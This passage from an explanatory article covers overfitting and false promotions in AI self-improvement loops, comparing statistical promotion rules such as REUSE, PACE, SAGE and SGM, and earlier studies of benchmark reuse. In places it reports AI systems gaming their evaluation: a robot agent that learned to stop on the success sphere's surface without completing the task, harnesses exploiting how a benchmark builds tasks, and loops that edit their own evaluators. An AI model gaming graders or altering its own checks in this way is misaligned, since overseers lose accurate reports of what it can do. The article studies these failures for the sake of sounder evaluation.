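# Generalisation and overfitting in AI self-improvement loops

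## What a self-improvement loop is and what it means for a gain to generalise

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system, or a model working on it, repeatedly proposes changes to that system, tests the changed versions and keeps those that score well. An early version of the idea was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. Such proofs are infeasible for a language model with a prompt and a set of tools, so current loops test each change instead. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, a coding agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, edited its own code and then ran the benchmark again for a new score.

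Measuring an improvement is weaker than proving it, because a score on a set of tasks can rise either because the system has become better at that kind of work or because the changes happen to suit those particular tasks. A system overfits when its changes raise the score on the tasks that guided them more than they raise performance on other tasks. A gain generalises to the extent that it also appears on tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

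### One round of the loop

A round begins with the current system, which may be a bare language model or an agent (a model that works in steps with tools and memory). A proposer, usually a language model and sometimes the current system itself, suggests one or more changes. The loop runs each changed version, called a candidate, on the search set (the tasks whose results guide the search) and compares its score with the current system's. If a candidate does well enough, the loop promotes it to be the current system for the next round. Otherwise the old system stays.

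*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) represents the decision in each round as a number from 0 to K, where K is the number of candidates and 0 means the loop rejected them all. In its experiments, a small language model proposed up to eight edits to a data-classification program in each of 200 rounds, which allows up to 1,600 comparisons on one fixed set of tasks.

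Whether a gain generalises depends heavily on what information the proposer receives, and also on the promotion rule. In the most restrictive designs, the proposer learns only which candidate, if any, was promoted. More often it receives scores and full records of failed attempts, which help it find real faults but also let it tailor a fix to one particular task. The simplest promotion rule takes the candidate with the highest score, however small the lead, while stricter rules require a lead that would rarely arise by chance. A false promotion is one that does not improve performance across the wider range of tasks, and later rounds build on it.

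### What changes, and where the feedback comes from

Some loops change the model's weights. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model collects or generates training data, filters it and trains on what remains, and an automated evaluation guides the next pass. Other loops leave the weights alone and edit the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. A person can read a harness edit and see whether a new rule applies generally, such as running the tests before finishing, or gives the answer to one task.

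A loop can also edit the improver, meaning the proposer together with the code and rules that govern how it makes and chooses changes. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent that rewrites other agents can itself be rewritten, and one of the comparison runs holds it fixed to test whether rewriting it helps. A few loops also alter the evaluator, so scores from earlier and later rounds may not be comparable.

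The feedback signal can be the model's own assessment of its work, the results of tests the model wrote, a score on a fixed benchmark, or an outside check such as a proof checker, a simulator or a human expert. Self-improvement can include outside checks; Yang and colleagues require only that the loop run without continuous human supervision. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of feedback by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's unaided assessment of itself. It reports that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order.

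Weak feedback is common in practice. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a census of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 20 of them, the signal that guides the loop includes the system's own judgement. Including learned judges, such as a second language model that grades the answers, raises the count to 34. In 14 studies the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those report no fixed outside reference for checking the changes.

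A loop can go wrong through either its choice of tasks or its grading, even when the other is sound, so both need checking. For example, a test suite may grade every answer correctly but cover only forty tasks. Even if a loop covers every possible task, a flawed judge may make the same mistake on all of them.

### True performance and the measured average

Sun and colleagues give the quantity that the loop ought to raise a standard definition. Let W be a random task from some distribution, and let s(A,W) be the score, between 0 and 1, of system A on that task. The true performance of A is then

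V(A) = E[s(A,W)],

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution, with common tasks counting for more than rare ones. Nobody can run a system on every possible task. The loop works instead with a finite search set of n tasks, W₁ to Wₙ, and computes

(1/n) × [s(A,W₁) + … + s(A,Wₙ)].

For a system chosen before the tasks were drawn, this average is an unbiased estimate of how the system would score across all tasks, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If scoring is pass/fail and the system would pass half of all tasks, the typical error with 60 tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. With 6,000 tasks it is about 0.65 points. But a self-improvement loop keeps the versions that scored well on the same tasks used to compute the average, and a high score comes partly from ability and partly from a lucky fit with the sample.

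This definition has two limits that matter later. V(A) refers to a particular distribution of tasks, and the distribution behind a benchmark may differ from the work people want done. V(A) is also "true" only in the sense that it is the exact average of s over that distribution, and s itself can be biased, for example if it comes from a judge that favours long answers.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

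Three measurements show where a gain comes from: one on the search set, one on fresh tasks of the same kind, and one on the wider work the system is meant to do. The following figures are invented.

| Invented example | Before the loop | After the loop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search set | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind | 50% | 56% | 6 |
| The wider work | 50% | 52% | 2 |

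Of the 15 points gained on the search set, 9 disappear on fresh tasks of the same kind (15 − 6). These points are fitted to the sample and come from remembered answers, special cases and lucky scores. Another 4 remain on fresh tasks but not on the wider work (6 − 2), and these are fitted to the benchmark or its grader. The last 2 points remain on both and are the general gain. Someone who saw only the search set would credit the loop with more than seven times its general gain.

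Using more tasks of the same kind shrinks the sample-fitted part of a gain. As n grows, the search-set average approaches V(A) for that distribution, and a fix for any single task changes the score less. Sun and colleagues measured this effect in a loop that promotes the candidate with the largest positive lead. The final improvement on the reused set exceeded the improvement on untouched data by 0.43 percentage points when the reused set had 2,000 tasks, and by 0.15 points when it had 10,000. Both differences are small compared with the real improvement of about 7 points, but many agent loops run on only a few dozen tasks.

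The benchmark-fitted part does not shrink in this way, because every additional task of the same kind has the same quirk. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports a case on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home. Evolved harnesses gained nearly as much on test tasks as on search tasks, yet on average 89% of the gain came from overfitting, for instance through fixed recipes that exploit how the benchmark builds its instances. A quirk in the grader can have the same effect. In their census, Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a change only after it had passed trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Over 123 rounds, the robot never completed the target task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful anywhere within a sphere, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Testing on more scenes would not have exposed the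 problem, because the evaluator would have rewarded the same behaviour in each one.

Real experiments seldom include all three measurements. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved a coding agent's harness on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and its score on those tasks rose by 42.4 points. With the harness frozen, the agent gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two other programming benchmarks. An earlier method with the same search budget gained 27.1 points on the 60 tasks, but lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro and gained 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The middle row of the table was not reported, so we can't tell how much of the better method's drop of about thirty points comes from fitting to the 60 exercises and how much from fitting to Polyglot as a whole.

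Subtraction also counts a point the same on every benchmark, whatever the starting score. The unevolved agent started at 50.8% on Polyglot but at 16.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a much harder benchmark. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for unequal starting points by dividing each gain by the distance between the starting score and a reference score. With a perfect score as the reference, Liu and colleagues' harness achieved 86% of the possible improvement on Polyglot, 12% on SWE-bench Pro and 23% on SWE-bench Multilingual. As a proportion of the starting score, the gains are 83%, 60% and 32%. Both measures show a smaller gain away from Polyglot, but how much smaller depends heavily on the measure, so the three-part split is best read as accounting on one common scale.

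### The steps of transfer

A gain may reach some parts of "the wider work" and not others. Transfer means that a gain persists on tasks, difficulties, domains or models that the loop did not use. Xu and colleagues, who test agents on games, divide it into steps. The first is a replay of the same instance, which tests only whether the agent has kept what it learned. The next steps are new instances at the same difficulty, then harder instances of the same game, then other games that rely mainly on the same ability (exploration, reasoning or planning), and finally games that rely mainly on a different one.

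The same steps apply outside games. For an agent that repairs software, new instances would be unseen bug reports of a familiar kind, and harder instances would be bugs whose repair spans many files. Writing a new feature would be another task, and legal research would be another domain. Each step exposes a different kind of narrowness. A memorised answer fails on new instances. A trial-and-error trick that works because small puzzles have few possible moves may succeed on new small puzzles but fail on larger ones. A correct rule about one game's scoring may hold at every difficulty but be useless in another game.

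Xu and colleagues call a gain self-improvement to the extent that it persists on instances, difficulties and tasks absent from the loop, and task fitting to the extent that it is confined to the training instances. Generalisation is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim of generalisation is incomplete without a statement of which kinds of new cases it covers. *HarnessCompass* (2026), for instance, evolves a harness on 50 tasks from a software benchmark and tests it on the other 450, which is a sound test of generalisation to new instances but not to other domains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) holds out tasks within each benchmark and adds five benchmarks that the first stage of evolution does not use.

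Transfer to another model is a separate kind of generalisation. Liu and colleagues evolved a harness around one model, and it raised the score by 10.0 points with that model and by 30.0 with a different one. So the changes were not fitted to the original model. But both figures come from the same 60 tasks that guided the search, and a harness full of hints about those tasks would also help a different model.

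### When a held-out set stops being held out

A held-out set consists of tasks whose results never reach the loop. While this holds, the system is independent of those tasks, and its average on them is an unbiased estimate of V(A). Once the results help decide which version survives, that independence is lost, even if the set is still labelled held-out. As Sun and colleagues put it, the candidates become functions of the evaluation set. The tasks then act as a second search set, and a lucky fit with them helps a version win.

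This can happen even if the proposer never reads a held-out task. A researcher can cause it by saving a version after every round, scoring them all on the held-out tasks and reporting the best, or by adjusting a setting after seeing the held-out score and running the loop again. Even a decision to accept or reject a change carries some information about the tasks used to make it, and a proposer can adapt to such decisions over hundreds of rounds. The usual remedy is a third set of tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 89 tasks of a terminal-use benchmark into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among the evolved harnesses and 34 for the final measurement. Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise, because with 34 pass/fail tasks, one task more or less changes a single run's score by almost three points.

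Chen and colleagues apply the strict standard in their census, counting a set as held out only if nobody used it to select changes, saved versions or settings. By that standard, 54 of the 90 studies (60%) test their final system on held-out tasks. Another 14 also use the evaluation tasks for selection, 5 use held-out tasks for only part of the main result, 8 do not state how the evaluation tasks relate to the loop, and 9 report no evaluation beyond the tasks that guided it. The 60% is probably too high, because an AI assistant did most of the coding, and the share was 45% in a random sample that a human coded independently.

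## How repeated selection on the same tasks inflates the score

A loop that uses the same tasks to choose between versions in every round will promote some changes that do not improve the system. Sun and colleagues trace these false promotions to three causes: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and using earlier results on the same tasks to propose later candidates. The first two cause errors even if every round uses new tasks, and standard statistical corrections account for both. The third arises only when the loop reuses its tasks, and the standard corrections do not account for it.

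### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose eight candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, and the loop scores each one on its own random sample of 100 tasks, then keeps the one with the highest score. The typical error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of eight independent scores is on average about 1.42 typical errors above the true value, so the winner's expected score is about 57%, even though it would average 50% on fresh tasks.

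Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it in general terms as an upward bias in the observed performance of the best-looking candidate. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a hundred candidates instead of eight, the winner's score would be about 12.5 points too high. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the bias. The bias also nearly vanishes when one candidate is far better than the rest, because that candidate then wins almost every time, whether or not its score was lucky.

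Most loops run every version on the same tasks, which removes much of the noise from comparisons between versions. A sample with many easy tasks raises every version's score, and this effect cancels when the loop compares two versions. Only tasks that one version passes and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. For two equally good versions that each pass half of all tasks, that difference has a typical error of 7.1 points when they run on separate samples of 100 tasks. When they run on the same 100 tasks and disagree on 10% of them, the typical error is √(0.1 / 100), or 3.2 points.

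Pairing shrinks the winner's curse but does not remove it. In the example, the top-scoring candidate's expected lead over an equally good current system falls from about 7 points to about 4.5, assuming the candidates differ from the current system on different tasks. At least one of the eight will still be ahead in about 99% of rounds. A rule that promotes a candidate for any positive lead will therefore promote one in almost every round, even when none is better than the current system.

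### Testing over many rounds

The loop can instead promote a candidate only if its lead would rarely arise by luck. A test with a 5% error rate still passes one useless candidate in twenty, on average. If the loop tests one useless candidate per round, the chance of at least one false promotion exceeds one half by round 14, and the expected number over 200 rounds is ten.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The experiment by Sun and colleagues has 1,600 possible comparisons, so each candidate has to pass at a significance level of 0.05 / 1,600, or about 0.00003. Because the correction counts every candidate, it also accounts for picking the best one in each round.

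### Adapting to earlier results

The Bonferroni correction relies on each test having its stated error rate, which holds only if the choice of candidate did not depend on the tasks in the test. This can fail badly. In an invented example with 2,000 evaluation tasks, each neutral tweak changes the outcome of 100 tasks and is as likely to break a task as to fix it. By luck, about one tweak in fifteen will fix at least 58 tasks and break at most 42. A proposer that tries 135 tweaks, or about 17 rounds of eight, can expect to find nine of these, none of which comes near the Bonferroni threshold on its own.

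Now the proposer combines the nine. If they affect separate tasks, the combined candidate fixes at least 522 tasks and breaks at most 378, a measured gain of more than 7 points. Luck would give a candidate chosen in advance a gain this large about once in a million times, so the combined candidate easily passes the Bonferroni threshold, even though its true gain is zero. The correction used the right number of tests, but the proposer had built the candidate from pieces that had already scored well by luck on these same tasks. This doesn't require ill intent, since a search normally builds on whatever scored well.

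Hiding the scores makes this harder but not impossible. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that sees only the promotion decisions. It combines a neutral tweak with a small genuine improvement. It sizes the improvement so that the candidate passes only if the evaluation tasks happen to favour the tweak. The promotion is legitimate, but it also shows the proposer that the tweak is lucky on those tasks. After collecting enough lucky tweaks, the proposer submits them all together with no further genuine improvement. Sun and colleagues prove that if a loop's threshold rises too slowly as promotions accumulate, such a proposer forces a false promotion with a probability that approaches one. The proof covers a particular class of threshold rules with graded scores, so it does not extend to every pass/fail test.

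### How REUSE sets its threshold

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, lets a loop keep one evaluation set for a whole run while limiting the chance of any false promotion. The proposer has unrestricted access to a separate set of development tasks. The evaluation set must be a random sample that played no part in development, and the proposer receives only one piece of feedback from it each round: which candidate, if any, won. This restriction also limits how much information about the evaluation tasks can leak.

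For each candidate, REUSE counts the tasks that only the candidate passes (wins) and the tasks that only the current system passes (losses), and ignores the rest. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it has at most a one-half chance of winning any task on which their results differ. REUSE therefore uses the paired sign test, which computes the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these tasks, would come up heads at least as often as the candidate won. A lead of eight tasks gives a probability of 0.004 if the candidate has eight wins and no losses, but about 0.25 if it has 58 wins and 50 losses.

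The candidate passes if this probability is small enough. REUSE sets the limit from an error budget for that particular test,

δ = α w_t v_p / (C(t−1,p) K^(p+1)).

Here α is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of promotions so far and K is the number of candidates per round. The weights w_t = 1/[t(t+1)] and v_p = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] divide α among the possible rounds and promotion counts, and each set of weights sums to at most one. The denominator counts the possibilities, with C(t−1,p) ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion, K^p ways to choose the winners of those rounds, and K candidates to test now.

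Counting histories solves the problem of adaptation because the development data, the proposer's random choices and the history of decisions together determine the set of candidates. In principle, someone could list the candidates for every possible history before looking at the evaluation set. Every comparison the loop makes would already be on that list, and each entry is an ordinary test of a fixed candidate. REUSE in effect applies a Bonferroni correction to the whole list instead of to the 1,600 tests that take place. The budgets add up to at most α, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

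If more than one candidate passes, REUSE promotes the one with the largest lead. In the published experiments, it uses half of δ for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. The running sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for the total gain.

The price is that later improvements have to be larger. For a large evaluation set of n tasks, Sun and colleagues show that the smallest true gain the test can reliably detect is about

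√(2d ln(2/δ) / n),

where d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the current system disagree. With K = 8, α = 0.05 and 10% disagreement, the formula gives the following values.

| Point in the run | Error budget δ | Detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 50, no promotions yet | 0.0000012 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
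| Round 50, after three promotions | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |

Promotions raise the threshold more than additional rounds do, because each promotion multiplies the number of possible histories. A loop can lower the threshold somewhat by using development data to choose a single candidate before it uses the evaluation set. K then equals 1 in the formula, and the last figure for 2,000 tasks drops from 5.7 to 4.9 points.

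This guarantee is much harder to meet on a small benchmark. With 60 tasks and 10% disagreement, the two versions differ on about six tasks. Even if the candidate wins all six, the sign-test probability is 0.016, well above the round 1 limit of about 0.0008. The candidate would need at least eleven wins and no losses, a gain of 18 points. A loop with a few dozen tasks therefore can't have this guarantee and also accept modest improvements.

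### What happened on Covertype

In their 200-round experiment, Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset that describes patches of forest by features such as elevation and soil type. The classifier had to tell one kind of tree cover from the other six. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, proposed changes to the classifier's settings, and each method ran with 30 random seeds. Sun and colleagues counted a promotion as false if it failed to raise accuracy on 50,000 held-out examples that no method used.

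The compared methods include simple best-of-K, which promotes the candidate with the largest positive lead. Another method, Elite, applies the same rule but starts each round from one of the four best-scoring versions so far. A third tests each candidate at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests.

| Promotion rule | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final gain, 2,000 tasks | Excess in measured gain, 2,000 tasks | Final gain, 10,000 tasks |
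|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 | 6.85 |
| 5% test per candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 7.19 |

Elite had the highest share of false promotions, at 20.7%, and REUSE had none. Almost a fifth of best-of-K's promotions were false, but it ended at practically the same accuracy as REUSE, and its measured gain was only slightly too high. The false promotions did little damage here. With 2,000 tasks, none of best-of-K's false promotions lowered accuracy by more than 0.89 percentage points, and real improvements in other rounds far outweighed them. The cautious Bonferroni rule did more damage, because with 2,000 tasks it rejected so many useful changes that it lost two thirds of the available gain.

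The averages also slightly overstate how well REUSE typically does. In four of its 30 runs with 2,000 tasks, it gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than the other methods gained in any run, while its remaining 26 runs averaged about 6.5 points. Its median gain was 6.9 points, against 7.2 for best-of-K.

REUSE's result is also hard to credit to the sign test alone, because its search worked differently. The other methods used the evaluation set in every round. REUSE improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and tested it on the evaluation set only when it was clearly ahead on those examples, which happened about four times per run in a follow-up with ten new seeds. Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that tested a candidate on the evaluation set in every round. With 2,000 tasks, it made only one promotion per run, also with no false promotions. So REUSE's progress depended heavily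 on a development set ten times the size of the evaluation set, which few agent benchmarks could supply.

A separate comparison isolates the test's effect better. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and let weak drafts through to the evaluation set. REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were not real improvements and accepted 47 that were. Without the test, the loop made six false promotions in ten runs, the worst of which lowered the score by 0.56 points. Still, the final accuracies with and without the test did not differ significantly.

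It is unclear how far this mild outcome carries over to self-improving agents. The proposer in this experiment could choose only from a short list of options, such as the depth of the decision trees or the subset of features, and the classifier learned from separate training data. The proposer could not write the answer to an evaluation task into the program, as an agent that edits its own prompts or code can. Also, 28 of the 30 best-of-K runs ended between 6.7 and 7.4 points, which suggests that almost any reasonable search of these options would reach about the same ceiling. A loop with more freedom and only a few dozen tasks could overfit more.

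### Tests of one change at a time

Two experiments with language-model agents found more serious harm. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models school mathematics problems while a separate language model suggested edits to their instructions. The edits were chosen using 40 problems and checked on 120 fresh ones. In one setting, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Keeping every edit that raised the score led to between 13 and 21 accepted edits per run, of which 72–100% were classed as false in the check, a label that includes edits with no effect. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The strongest, with 3 billion parameters, lost nothing on balance, although all its accepted edits were classed as false. These rates are rough because they come from three runs per model and a check in which one problem is worth 0.8 points.

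PACE replaces the simple rule with a betting game. Each candidate starts with a stake of 1. Each task it wins against the current system multiplies the stake by 1.5, each loss halves it, and ties do not count. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes as few as eight straight wins. If a candidate is no better than the current system, the bets are at best fair, and a theorem about fair games shows that its stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds no matter when the loop stops testing, so the loop can accept a clear winner after a few tasks and skip the rest.

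In a second setting, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. In every run, PACE removed it and changed nothing else. The simple rule also made several false changes, and with the 3-billion-parameter model its final gain varied far more between runs (54 points with a standard deviation of 30, against 74 with a standard deviation of 4 for PACE). This kind of harm can't be detected from a single run, but in their census, Chen and colleagues found that only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more runs of the full loop on tasks or checks outside the loop's own development scores.

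PACE's limit applies to each candidate separately, so over 200 useless candidates it would still permit ten false promotions on average. The limit also depends on each comparison being fair for a useless candidate, which may not be true if the proposer has already adapted to the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats the effect of reusing problems as a question for experiments. There is a practical reason not to add a correction over the whole run, since the one ZayxShawn tried at a strict setting rejected the planted improvement altogether.

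In the second experiment, reported in *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit a written document of procedures and tool rules. An edit can raise the average score and still break many tasks that the agent used to solve. With DeepSeek-V4, one of the four models tested, edits accepted based on their average score broke 36.5% of the previously solved tasks on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark. SAGE accepts an edit only if a paired test favours it and the share of broken tasks stays under a cap.

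Both gates received edits from the same optimizer, with equal numbers of proposals and tokens. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and it raised one LiveMath result from 34.15 to 48.78. That difference is far larger than any on Covertype, and it is evidence that false promotions are not always harmless. But the improvement comes from the whole gate, including the cap on broken tasks, so it does not measure the harm from selection luck alone. Like PACE, SAGE tests each edit by itself and gives no guarantee for the whole run.

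### Guarantees for a whole run, and for the final score

An earlier method, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (SGM; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), does cover the whole run, but differently from REUSE. It freezes each candidate before its final test, then draws new evidence for that test alone. The permitted error shrinks with each attempt, for instance as α/[k(k+1)] for attempt k, so the total never exceeds α. Because the evidence is new each time, SGM works without counting possible histories.

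SGM can gather new evidence without new tasks by drawing a new random sample, with replacement, from the same fixed pool. The guarantee then covers performance only on that pool, not on the wider population of tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also notes this difference from REUSE. If a candidate has overfitted by memorising the answers to a pool of 40 tasks, SGM will still correctly certify that it does better on those tasks.

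Wu and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an image classifier that could change its own learning rate. The first change won 3,941 of the sampled comparisons and lost 954, so SGM accepted it. The second scored 0.43 points higher on development data but won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so SGM kept the existing version. On separate images, the rejected change raised the score by 0.04 points.

The simulations, like Covertype, suggest that reducing false promotions does not necessarily improve performance. Compared with a 5% test on every attempt, SGM cut the share of runs with any false promotion from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. At least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only errors were changes with no effect. SGM also performed worse than the 5% test by the end in all four settings, because its stricter limits rejected useful changes. One modest improvement had a 29%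 chance of acceptance at the 5% level, but under 5% at the level that applies to the tenth attempt. In a different simulation, which compared SGM with a brief screening and no proper test, 76.5% of the screening-only runs made a false promotion, and all of those runs accepted a harmful change. The first proper test removed all of these errors, and SGM's extra strictness brought no further benefit.

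Another approach leaves the promotions unchanged and corrects only the score reported at the end. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SIREN, which needs a fixed shortlist of the search's best prompts and a pool of tasks that the search never used. SIREN splits the pool at random, weights the prompts by their scores on one part and measures them on the other, then averages the results over several splits. Because it runs only after the search has finished, it cannot prevent a loop from building on a false promotion halfway through.

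On mathematics and law questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the winner's score on the tasks used to pick it was, on average, about 1 to 3 points higher than SIREN's reference value. In their main experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another receives only about 10% more weight, so the reference value is close to the average of the shortlist. Part of the gap therefore comes from the winner being better than the average prompt, rather than from luck.

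All of these guarantees apply only to the distribution that the benchmark samples. REUSE comes closest to a guarantee about new tasks, but only for tasks of the same kind, scored in the same way. With enough tasks, a fixed recipe like those in the harnesses evolved on ALFWorld would pass the sign test in REUSE, because its advantage on the benchmark's distribution is real. So would a change that exploits an error in the grader. ZayxShawn notes the reverse limitation in PACE, whose test has no evidence for accepting an improvement that helps only with kinds of problem missing from the development set.

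## Why reusing a test often does less harm than theory allows

Machine-learning researchers ran a similar loop by hand long before agents did. They changed a model, scored it on a shared test set, published whatever scored higher and began again from the best published result. In theory, years of this could have raised the scores with little real progress. Two studies from 2019 found little of this effect.

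### Lower scores on new tests, but the same progress

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

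The improvements can be real even if every model scores lower on new images. That depends on whether the models that did better on the original test still do better on the new images, and by how much.

| Accuracy | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| *Difference* | *12.8 points* | *22.4 points* |
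| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| *Difference* | *26.4 points* | *28.2 points* |

Across all the models, each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, lost the least accuracy on the new images. They should have lost the most if researchers had mainly fitted their models to the old test images.

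Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images in their pool, the models scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet test. Random variation in a sample of 10,000 images would change the scores by only about one point either way, which is too little to explain the drop.

Measuring gains in percentage points somewhat overstates how well they transfer to the new test, because a model already near 100% on the easier original test has little room left to gain there. The best CIFAR-10 model made one ninth as many errors as the random-features model on the original images, but one sixth as many on the new ones. By that measure, progress was a little smaller on the new images, but most of it carried over.

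Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of unequal difficulty because the test set is normally split at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, while their scores on the private part stay hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of them the scores agreed closely. Even among the top submissions, any inflation of the public score was typically small, for example less than one point of accuracy.

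Most of the exceptions had an identifiable cause. One competition had only 400 public and 100 private examples. In another, on brain recordings, the organisers split the data by person rather than at random, so contestants could exploit the difference between the two parts.

Later evidence is less reassuring but doesn't overturn this result. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with wide gaps between public and private scores, but it picked some of them for the size of the gap, so they can't show how common such gaps are. A large reanalysis of automated tuning by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) found that overfitting to the validation data was common but usually mild, though the tuned settings sometimes did worse on new data than the defaults.

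### Counting the possible messages

One explanation for this robustness is that the method that wins a long search is usually easy to describe. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the winning method often consists of a few familiar choices, such as network type, optimizer and learning rate. Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021 to measure overfitting by the length of such a description. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) test the idea on AI research agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

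The mathematics is short. Take a system that someone fixed before seeing the validation set (the machine-learning name for examples that guide the choice between versions), and suppose that each of the n examples gives a score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the measured average misses the true performance by more than ε:

Pr(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

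Now suppose that the final system can depend on the validation set only through one of M possible messages. Each message leads to one particular system, so there are at most M systems to worry about, and all of them were fixed before anyone saw the validation data. The chance that any of them has an error above ε is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2M e^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to a permitted failure rate δ and solving for ε gives

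ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of the chosen system is within ε of its true performance, regardless of how the search arrived at the message. REUSE uses the same kind of count when it lists the possible histories of a loop.

The bound grows slowly because M appears inside a logarithm. The following values are for 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05.

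| What the final system depends on | M | Largest error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the validation set | 1 | 1.9 points |
| A recipe chosen from a list of a million | 10⁶ | 4.2 points |
| 700 yes/no answers, of which 20 are yes | C(700,20) | 9.6 points |
| 700 yes/no answers in any pattern | 2⁷⁰⁰ | 22.1 points |

Worst-case theory, as in the last row, has to allow for everything the search could have learned. If the winning recipe would have been on a list of a million recipes written in advance, the second row applies, even if the search took 700 attempts.

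Similarity between competing models is another possible explanation, besides short descriptions. Bertran and colleagues also cite Mania and colleagues (2019), who found that such models tend to make very similar predictions. Luck can then affect the difference between their scores only on the few examples where they disagree, just as in the paired comparisons between versions of an agent.

### Passing a result through a few tokens

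Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can be restarted with no memory of its earlier runs on a benchmark. Bertran and colleagues use this to measure how much of a search's result fits into a short message. An agent called the explorer edits a training script, trains a model, receives a validation score and repeats, for up to several hundred rounds. A second agent, the compressor, reads the records of the search and describes the best strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third, the reproducer, gets only this description, the training data and some starter code. It can't see the validation set or tune anything. All three are copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

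One 63-token prompt for CIFAR-10, for instance, gives the layer widths, learning rate and batch size for a small image network and includes an instruction to the reproducer not to alter the training images. Bertran and colleagues ran the test at each of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. They counted a reproduction as successful if its validation result was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's.

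| Task | Validation examples | Reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
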